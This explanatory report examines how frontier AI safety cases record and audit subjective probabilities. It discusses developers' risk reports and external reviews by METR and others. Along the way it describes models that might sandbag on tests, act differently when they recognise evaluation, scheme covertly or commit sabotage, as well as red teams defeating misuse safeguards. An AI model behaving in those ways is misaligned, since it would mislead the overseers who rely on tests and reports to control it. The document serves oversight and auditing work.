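# How safety cases should document and audit the subjective probabilities they depend on

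## What are the subjective probabilities in a safety case, and why do they need checking?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The method comes from industries where a failure can kill people. Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the car industry and health care later adopted it. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting it to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Much of the argument in such a case depends on someone's estimate of how likely something is.

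*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a safety case informs a decision. The developer writes it before a major step such as releasing a model, a reviewer examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. Everyone involved presumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The case has to state its objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. One sample objective treats the risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people, a probability that nobody can check by waiting to see how often such events happen.

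### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases often consist of claims about the world, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) gives an example from when developers mostly argued that their models were too weak to do serious harm. The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That is too broad to test, so the developer splits it into specific routes to harm. In one, the model enables a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

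Nobody will use a real power station to test whether the model can help a non-expert carry out an attack. The developer therefore substitutes a claim about practice exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, and uses the scores as evidence. The developer argues that if the model cannot help a non-expert beat a set score on the exercises, it cannot help one attack real infrastructure either.

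The argument now depends on the substitution, which holds only if the exercises and test conditions resemble real attacks. Scores on the exercises can't show that they do. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting the substitution through experiments with human participants or experts' estimates of how well a given kind of attacker would perform. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on. They call this a defeater, meaning a specific doubt that would undermine the claim if it held.

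Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticize this template for attaching evidence directly to its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Somebody judged that the evidence was enough, and without the argument a reader cannot find out why.

### Probability as a degree of belief

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) traces the theory back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Rare events don't happen often enough for us to measure their probability as a long-run frequency, as we can with the share of die throws that show six. For these events, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024)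 recommends subjective probability, partly because the usual alternative is words such as "likely", which mean different things to different people.

Uncertainty can come from chance variation or from lack of knowledge, and the University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a roulette wheel. Before the spin, nobody can know where the ball will land, no matter how much they study. After the spin, the result is fixed, but a player with their back to the wheel still doesn't know it. Suppose the ball has landed on 10 and the croupier tells only one player that the number is even. On a wheel with 37 pockets, that player should now give the number 10 a probability of 1 in 18, the other should stay at 1 in 37, and neither is mistaken.

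Whether a finished AI model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure is already settled, even if nobody knows the answer. A developer who puts the probability at 20% is describing the limits of their own knowledge, and better tests could change the figure. The number of people who will attempt an attack next year depends partly on chance, which no test of the model will remove. A risk estimate usually combines both kinds of uncertainty, and a regulator needs to know how much of each it contains, because demanding more research makes sense only for the part that research can reduce.

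Two competent people can therefore honestly give different probabilities for the same model. A reviewer has no correct answer to compare them with, so they must examine the evidence and reasoning behind each. This is easier with expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs, usually as probabilities or ranges, and explain their reasons. The NRC cautions that elicitation evaluates existing knowledge and does not necessarily create new knowledge.

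### Where judgment enters an AI safety case

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. Someone has to judge where to set the threshold, and Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must justify that choice, not just report that the model stayed below the threshold. Someone must then judge whether the model has crossed it. In early 2025, Anthropic wrote of "a substantial probability" that its next model might require stricter safeguards, which is a subjective probability expressed in words.

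Tests inform this judgment but do not settle it. A high score shows that the model can do the task, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough, since better prompts, software tools and further training can all raise performance sharply. Goemans and colleagues add that a state attacker may hold better training data than the evaluators do, and that a model might deliberately underperform. Even a sound test may be weak evidence about the ability that matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) summarises a 2026 analysis in which Barrett and co-authors examined a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacked the ability to act by stealth and lacked basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. They found that the test tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, which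 concerned abilities relevant to real deployment.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using an AI model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define it as a difference between two risks:

U = R(model released with safeguards) − R(no model released)

In each case the yearly risk is

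R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after the attacker has invested time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt.

Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the value of p(t) when no model is available. Tests of the model's abilities help them estimate how p(t) changes once attackers can use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel expects 20 attempts a year and thinks the model raises the average chance of success from 1% to 3%. The uplift is 0.4 extra successful attacks a year. A panel that expected five attempts would get 0.1 from the same test results, which provide no evidence about how many attempts to expect. Experiments can measure some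 of the change in p(t) by giving volunteers a task with and without the model, but they are expensive, and volunteers may lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers.

Mitigation efficacy is the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard stops, or the factor by which it cuts the risk. It seems the easiest of these quantities to measure. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and records how many hours its members need to get each harmful request answered. The time this adds to an attack lowers the chance of success in the formula above.

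Applying the red team's hours to real attackers again requires judgment. Experts must decide whether the test requests resemble what attackers would ask, and allow for tactics that the red team cannot legally use. The safeguards can also become less effective after release, when far more people start looking for ways around them and sharing what they find. More generally, the AI Security Institute says in *Safety cases at AISI* that a red team's failure to break a safeguard counts as evidence only alongside an argument that the team was capable and had good reason to try.

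In the outline of the finished case, four supporting points cite only "Expert assessment" as evidence. One of them is that the experts estimated the model's inputs conservatively, so the only evidence that these estimates were cautious is itself expert opinion. Clymer and colleagues were illustrating a method with a hypothetical developer, and they call the inputs highly uncertain. It would be unfair to judge the outline as a finished product, but it does show how much a real developer would have to fill in.

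### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

A safety case might state that the yearly chance of harm is below 1%, and that the developer is 95% sure of this. The 1% is part of the claim and describes the AI system in use. The 95% describes how far the developer trusts the argument for the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can add that they are 95% confident, a figure based on their forecasting record. If the forecast were instead "an 80% chance of sun", the 80% would describe the weather.

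A regulator who confuses the chance of harm with the developer's confidence in its claim about that chance can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the legal limit is a 1% chance of harm a year, the developer is 95% confident that its system meets the limit, and the true chance is 30% if the developer's argument fails. The 5% of doubt then contributes 0.05 × 30%, or 1.5 percentage points, which already exceeds the limit. The other 95% adds at most 0.95 points. The regulator should put the chance of harm between 1.5% and 2.5%, although the developer has said nothing false. To work this out, the regulator needs an estimate of the chance of harm if the claim is wrong, which a safety case that reports only the claim doesn't include.

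Developers can also shift some uncertainty between a claim and their confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can make a very strong claim with lower confidence or a weaker claim with higher confidence. Anyone who compared two safety cases by their claims alone would favour the developer who made the stronger claim. The template by Goemans and colleagues treats claims as either true or false and leaves out confidence altogether, a limitation they acknowledge.

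The comparison with weather forecasting is imperfect because a forecaster can check predictions against thousands of past days, while a developer with a new kind of model has few or no past safety cases to score. The developer's 95% is then also a subjective probability, and needs the same scrutiny as the estimates it depends on.

### What a reviewer cannot learn from a bare number

Suppose a safety case gives a safeguard's efficacy as 0.95 without further detail. The regulator cannot tell whether the figure came from an outside specialist or from the engineer who built the safeguard, or whether that person gave it before or after seeing the red team's results. Someone whose bonus or shares depend on the release has a reason to round up, and may do so without noticing. Barrett and colleagues observe that third parties will struggle to trust a developer's argument when its probabilities are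 subjective and nobody outside can reproduce them or follow the reasoning. The choice of expert matters especially in this field because, according to the AI Security Institute, researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work.

The regulator also cannot tell whether the number matters. A fall in efficacy from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the share of harmful attempts that get through, from 5% to 10%. If the case would still meet its risk limit at 0.80, the reviewer can spend time elsewhere, but if it fails at 0.94, the conclusion depends on one person's estimate being accurate to the second decimal place.

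Honest experts also get probabilities wrong. O'Hagan describes studies that asked people for ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value. In some studies, as few as 65% of the ranges contained it. Part of that gap may be because researchers chose questions with surprising answers, so the figure doesn't show how well AI specialists would do. O'Hagan also ran a small experiment in which course participants estimated the longest time a drive to Heathrow might take. Some gave a limit they were 95% confident of, and others gave one they were "almost sure" of. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes, so the stated 95% apparently meant little more than "very likely".

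Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that nobody tests in this way. Feakins and colleagues warn that such a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors had already decided.

### Two fields that already depend on expert judgment

Nuclear regulators use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be. Analysts start from an event that could upset the plant, such as a broken cooling pipe, and trace what follows if each safety system and operator action works or fails. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the reactor core. As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains, further stages estimate releases of radioactivity and the harm to people and land. The results inform decisions about design and regulation. For example, the NRC drew on experts' estimates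 of pipe-break frequencies when it proposed revising its emergency-cooling rules. Analysts need experts because the events are so rare. Some valves suffer a large internal leak about once in 100 million hours or less often, which is more than 11,000 years of operation for a single valve. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, on a major US reactor study, notes that experiment and observation had not settled many such questions, so the specialists who had studied them had the best information.

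In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether a treatment's benefits justify its cost to the health system, a process called health technology appraisal. When NICE recommends that the National Health Service fund a treatment, the service must normally do so within three months (NICE, 2022). A clinical trial may follow cancer patients for only a few years, but the economic model requires an estimate of how many will be alive long afterwards, and different statistical curves can give very different estimates. Companies therefore ask clinicians which curve is most plausible, or what share of patients will survive to a given year. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* holds that accountability requires such judgments to be explicit and their use transparent. Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025) report in *Structured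 expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* that readers often regard the results as "best guesses" when they cannot see the method.

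## What do AI developers now disclose about the judgments behind their risk conclusions?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans to report every three to six months on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The 186-page August 2026 edition covers misalignment, among other subjects. Misalignment means roughly that a model "thinks" or acts in ways a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". To check that conclusion, an auditor would have to find out what "low" means and who made the judgment.

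### What the grades mean

The argument consists mainly of eight claims, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and assesses in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In simplified wording, they are:

| Claim | What Anthropic is judging | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether its models have strong abilities to misbehave covertly | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment it already knows about | "low" |
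| 3 | Whether its models have severe, unknown misalignment across many situations | "very unlikely" |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts | "low", with less confidence than claim 3 |
| 5 | Whether it would prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | "likely" |
| 6 | Whether it would prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | "somewhat likely" |
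| 7 | Whether its list of eight routes to harm is complete enough | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose | "low" |

Anthropic defines many of the terms in the middle column. For example, it counts misalignment as known if there is reason to think it likely exists. But Mowshowitz does not think a strict definition separates the grades "very low", "low" and "medium", and so calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

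Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be very low but "not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In an April 2026 report on a stronger model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Since the risk rose and the grade stayed the same, "very low" must cover a range, but nobody outside the company knows its upper limit.

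The executive summary of the system card for the next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low", to match the body of the document. The error was probably clerical, but no reader could have caught it by comparing the evidence with a definition. Seven weeks later, Anthropic deliberately changed the grade to "low" in the August report.

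Developers disclose some numbers, but not where they would help most. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says it is prioritising forms of AI sabotage that could cause "a very large increase" in the likelihood of other catastrophes. A footnote gives the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more, which would raise a 2% chance of catastrophe to at least 3%, or a 0.02% chance to at least 0.03%. Anthropic doesn't give the starting probability, and it describes the likelihood of sabotage only in words such as "very unlikely" and "highly plausible".

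### From eight grades to one

Anthropic does explain how the claims are meant to fit together. It divides the misalignment risk along its eight listed routes into three types: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. For each type, the risk is a product:

risk = P × H × U

For each of three types of misalignment, P is the probability that it occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that Anthropic fails to prevent. The covered risk is the sum of P × H × U across the three types. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure P, H, and U.

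For unknown, pervasive misalignment, P is "very unlikely" in claim 3, and prevention is "somewhat likely" in claim 6, which gives a rough idea of U. None of the eight claims includes a separate grade for H. One reader could reasonably take the two phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 75% chance of preventing the harm, so P × U would be 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.25%. Another could reasonably take them to mean 10% and 55%, so P × U would be 0.10 × 0.45, or 4.5%, which is 18 times as much.

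The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledges that if claim 1 is false, and its models can misbehave covertly, many of the other claims fail too. The value of U should therefore describe how well Anthropic would prevent harm if its models were pervasively misaligned and it had not noticed. Mowshowitz rejects claim 6 because a company is unlikely to have countered a problem it failed to detect. A reader who multiplied the small chance of misalignment by the company's general record of preventing harm would underestimate the risk.

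In claim 8, Anthropic grades the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low". A sum of risks cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the overall grade must be at least "low". Yet Anthropic writes that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Either "low" means something different in claim 8 or the addition is wrong. Anthropic says it chose "low" for the overall grade to reflect greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it makes the final grade a separate judgment rather than a combination of the other eight.

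The same report is better on novel biological weapons, where Anthropic gives ranges. According to Mowshowitz, each threat actor has a 1–10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance per decade of being released, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate for the whole sequence and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

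Readers can check these figures. The three upper values multiply to 1 in 500 and the three lower values to 1 in 200,000. Both products are a tenth of the corresponding overall estimate, which would fit an assumption of about ten threat actors and suggests an answer to Mowshowitz's question about how many actors Anthropic has in mind. Mowshowitz can also dispute one step without rejecting the rest, and thinks the 5–20% is far too low given the history of accidents. Readers couldn't check or dispute a phrase like "somewhat likely" in this way. The figures also show how imprecise the judgment is, since the high estimate is 400 times the low one.

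### Who made the judgments

The 2025 pilot report names its four authors and the two colleagues who wrote an internal review. Readers can see who is responsible for the document, but not who decided that a particular claim was "unlikely" or whether that person had helped to build the model.

In the passages of the August report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic usually attributes its judgments to "we". On the danger that AI could automate research and development, it admits that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" and calls severe effects "at least plausible". Disclosing the disagreement is useful, but a range of staff estimates would have shown whether they ran from 5% to 10% or from 1% to 60%. The source is clearer for the estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10%. It comes from one interviewee, so readers know to give it little weight.

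Some judgments are easy to overlook because they are reported alongside measurements. Anthropic tests whether models can find the causes of technical problems that its staff have already solved. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The gap between the two figures is reassuring, but it depends on the 85%, which is a judgment. An auditor would need to know how Anthropic chose that figure and whether it did so before seeing Model 2's score.

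Anthropic also changed the wording of a threshold. The test used to be whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors produce novel weapons, and is now whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. That doesn't settle whether they would have met the old one. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, but an auditor should see the judgment under both wordings.

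The August report includes a review by Claude. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, Claude noted its conflict of interest, judged the draft candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. It said that the first two would have been worth covering in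 more detail if it had had more time.

The most valuable part of the review for an auditor of judgments is Claude's remark about how Anthropic reached the grade. Claude wrote that the move from "very low" to "low" had been "genuinely contested", with senior staff arguing on both sides. The grade alone does not show this dispute, and Claude did not say how many people disagreed or what persuaded the rest. It could learn of the dispute because it had access to internal messages, which an outside reviewer would also need. Its review cannot replace an outside one, because Claude is among the models whose safety is in question. The Next Web reports that the trust that can demand an external review of the report has not done so.

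Google DeepMind has published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise is that a model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause such harm. DeepMind labelled the support for this premise "expert consensus". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) found that this support consisted of two cited sources, which at most supported the weaker view that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also cited other sources that disagree about how much awareness is needed and of what kind.

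Two papers do not establish a consensus, even if both are right. DeepMind would have had to ask a stated group of experts the same question and report how many disagreed. The reviewers found a similar gap in the support for the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The support was labelled "threat modelling and examples", but they found only a short paragraph arguing from analogy. They cited as counterexamples the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could still defend a narrower premise about deliberate sabotage, but it would have to state that premise explicitly.

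In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should in future need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Bu (卜) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

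This would create a written record of at least two people's views of the same risk, which Anthropic's published grades do not provide, and it would record disagreement before the decision. But the procedure Bu describes does not require anyone to state the risk as a probability, name the evidence behind each estimate, or record why a leader chose not to use the veto. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid, and the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Unless a regulator can also see the dissent report, it will help OpenAI's leaders more than it helps the regulator.

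### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the reasoning

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Each time it agreed with the conclusion and objected to part of the argument.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also questioned key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

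METR then graded the major claims separately for analytical rigour, adequacy of information and its own agreement. For the main conclusion, it found at least one significant problem with the rigour and another with the information, but still marked "Agree". One of its smaller objections shows how a reviewer can fault an argument and still accept its conclusion. Anthropic had counted Opus 4's vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in its input as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that the two are largely unrelated. Removing that evidence weakens the argument slightly, but the conclusion still holds if the other evidence is strong enough.

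Anthropic's pilot report estimated the strength of the mitigating factors for each route to harm, but METR found the relative importance of the sources behind the report's main claims unclear. It asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it proved wrong. This is a modest request that would save a reviewer much of the work. METR's list of objections shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft to 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the published review, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. METR was also not entirely consistent about the conclusion, agreeing in its summary that the risk is "low" but in its detailed assessment that it is "very low".

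METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* concerned a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again shared the unredacted text. Anthropic had committed to writing sabotage reports for such models "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of whether they had crossed a capability threshold. The report still ends with a subjective assessment that the risk is "very low but not negligible". METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how far to trust the alignment tests, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR considered several supporting claims weak without further analysis and recommended investigating these problems more deeply.

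METR nevertheless agreed with the grade, but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use in which no major incident had occurred. That record is fair evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody could have had it on the day of release. METR's agreement in March therefore does not show that Anthropic's argument would have justified releasing the model.

In its May review, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February report that graded the danger of models automating research as "very low". METR would probably have disagreed with that grade based on the original report's evidence alone. It accepted the grade because of its own later tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field.

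Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's own staff about their use of the model, in effect an informal expert elicitation. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing unsuitable. It recommended that Anthropic address all three problems and also use other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions, meaning answers in which things called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public material for the review, which included the survey questions and details of follow-up with participants.

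In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low", but it reached its own judgment on partly different evidence. A regulator would therefore learn little about the quality of Anthropic's case from the agreement alone. METR grades reasoning and conclusions separately, so readers can see that agreement with a conclusion is not endorsement of the argument for it. Regulators could require any reviewer to do the same.

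The six reviewers of DeepMind's argument had less access. Each worked on it about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no definition of "severe harm", so they had to adopt their own, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had only published it as research, which affects how strict a reviewer should be.

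DeepMind listed several defeaters of its own argument and concluded that the argument would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues assume that DeepMind accepted the remaining risk, but DeepMind neither quantified that risk nor explained why it was acceptable. A developer that calls a doubt important and proceeds anyway has judged how likely the doubt is to be correct. DeepMind disclosed its doubts, which many developers don't, but not those judgments. The reviewers recommend asking developers how confident they are in the main claim, or at least in the parts they consider weakest. They also recommend that whoever asks form a view first, so that the developer's answer does not sway them.

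They found this hard to do in numbers themselves. Two of them tried weighing the evidence with a formal method that compares how likely a test result would be if a claim were true and if it were false. The exercise made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful. They instead reported five verbal categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because the required probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They explained that the categories describe how strongly evidence supports a claim and not how probable the claim is, an explanation that Anthropic's grades lack.

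### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the current interest in auditing safety cases is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. The science is young, and it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment tests because they are aligned or because training has taught them to pass. Cotra would rather see companies and independent investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could form their own judgments on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators'.

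Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn each other's methods in enough detail to copy them, which is difficult in private because of legal and social obstacles between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less than company staff from moving quickly, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

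METR's May review supports her. A reader who saw only the grade "very low" could not have known that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, whereas anyone with the survey responses could find the mistake. Still, evidence cannot replace a record of the developer's judgment, because competent people can draw different probabilities from the same results. Without that record, a regulator can form its own estimate but cannot see where the developer's differs, or whether the developer revised it when the evidence changed.

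Anthropic says it withholds some details because they could help people misuse its models, and others because they are commercially sensitive. METR found these reasons valid for the redactions in the 2025 pilot report, which covered matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR thought publishing this material would have done little for safety or transparency, or even caused harm. At METR's request, Anthropic added a summary of some redacted information about differences between models. Cotra also accepts limits on disclosure. METR published an appendix on methods with its own investigation of a security incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, but did not publish its prompts or code.

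Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who must keep evidence secret state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. They also recognise that published criticism may discourage companies from releasing safety cases. Legal duties to disclose would reduce that risk.

These reasons for secrecy apply much less to the judgments. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that Anthropic uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below, say, 5%, and an attacker would gain nothing from learning that four of seven assessors preferred "low" to "very low". Staff might speak less freely if their names appeared beside their estimates, but a company can publish the spread of estimates anonymously. It can also explain why a grade changed, as Anthropic has done. The August report's section on chemical and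 biological weapons changes a February assessment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic explained that the earlier report had not considered the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models, where safeguards against biological misuse had been switched off for eleven months.

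## Should a safety case put numbers on its judgments, and can they be combined?

Giving a probability range for each of Anthropic's eight verbal grades would show what the grades mean, but not how to combine them. Safety engineers have published at least a dozen methods for turning confidence in many small claims into confidence in one large claim, with little evidence that the results are reliable.

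### Words or numbers

In 1961, American officials deciding whether to back an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had an assessment that gave the plan a "fair chance". They interpreted the phrase differently, which contributed to the plan's failure. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2025), takes this example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases.

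Even one person may not use a verbal scale consistently. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge how strongly example arguments supported their conclusions, on a five-step scale with phrases such as "with very high confidence". Some students later judged the same conclusion again from the same premises. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that the students' two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, depending on the kind of argument. One step is the difference between "very low" and "low". Experienced assessors might do better than students. Numbers would not by themselves make anyone more consistent, but they would show whether a person had moved from 4% to 6% or from 4% to 40%.

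A number is also easier than a word to correct once outcomes are known. If a developer calls 20 events "unlikely" and three happen, it can still defend its judgment, because unlikely events sometimes happen. If it had given each event a 5% chance, it would have expected one to happen, and three would be a reason to re-examine its judgment. A regulator can recalculate a risk with 10% in place of 5%, but has no comparable way to vary "unlikely". Allowing for the chance that the developer's whole argument is wrong also requires a number, as in the earlier example of a 1% legal limit.

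Numbers can mislead people just as badly. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers expressed in words their serious concerns about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby present this as the counterpart to the Bay of Pigs. Graydon and Holloway of NASA warn of "overprecision", in which readers trust a judgment too much because it looks exact.

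A numerical target also tempts people to work backwards. If a developer needs 95% confidence before release, it can calculate the score each part of the argument must get, and experts who know those scores may find reasons to give them. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors scale a calculated result up or down, or replace it. This can be reasonable, for instance when an argument rests on an unusually well-tested theory. But Barrett and colleagues, who tried the method on an AI safety case in 2025, caution that such adjustments are subjective and make results harder to reproduce.

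Many people who work on safety cases share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used a probability model and found that experts could give useful estimates for it. Most safety-case analysis in frontier AI is still qualitative, and Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for such complex and uncertain systems. Arguing over whether a probability is 0.8 or 0.9 also takes time away from checking whether the tests measure the right thing.

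Supporters of numbers can meet the charge of false precision by giving a range. "Between 2% and 20%" is more informative than "unlikely" and plainly imprecise. Anthropic's bioweapon estimates span such a wide range that nobody would mistake them for a measurement. Pressure to meet a target also distorts verbal ratings, not just numerical ones. A developer that needs a "low" rating can write "low", and without a definition nobody can show that the evidence supports a different rating.

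Graydon and Holloway answer the argument that regulators must assess confidence somehow and so should use the methods available. They say that a number no better founded than a verbal judgment may do more harm, because people will trust it more. It is also not enough for a method to be systematic, since one that always returned "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable but measure nothing.

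These objections are much stronger against a combined figure than against a single judgment. An expert who says 10% and gives reasons has stated a belief that others can dispute. A 95% calculated from dozens of such beliefs may not match what any of the experts believes, and it doesn't show which inputs came from strong evidence and which were guesses. Developers should therefore give a range for each judgment that matters, with written reasons, and should have to justify any combined figure separately.

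### Two rules for combining confidence

In Assurance 2.0, a safety case divides its main claim into subclaims, as in the earlier cyber template. A step in the argument may need a side-claim, which states a condition for the step to work. For example, an emergency drill supports a claim about real emergencies only if the drill was realistic. Confidence in a claim is the subjective probability that it is true, and doubt is 1 minus confidence.

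Suppose a parent claim needs all *n* of its subclaims and side-claims to be true. Write c₁, c₂ and so on for confidence in each of them, and d₁, d₂ and so on for the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed two ways to calculate confidence in the parent:

Product rule: confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ), or zero if the doubts add up to more than 1

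The product rule is correct if the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change confidence in another. The sum of doubts does not need independence, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of both rules. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the rule gives a minimum confidence that all the claims are true, however they are related.

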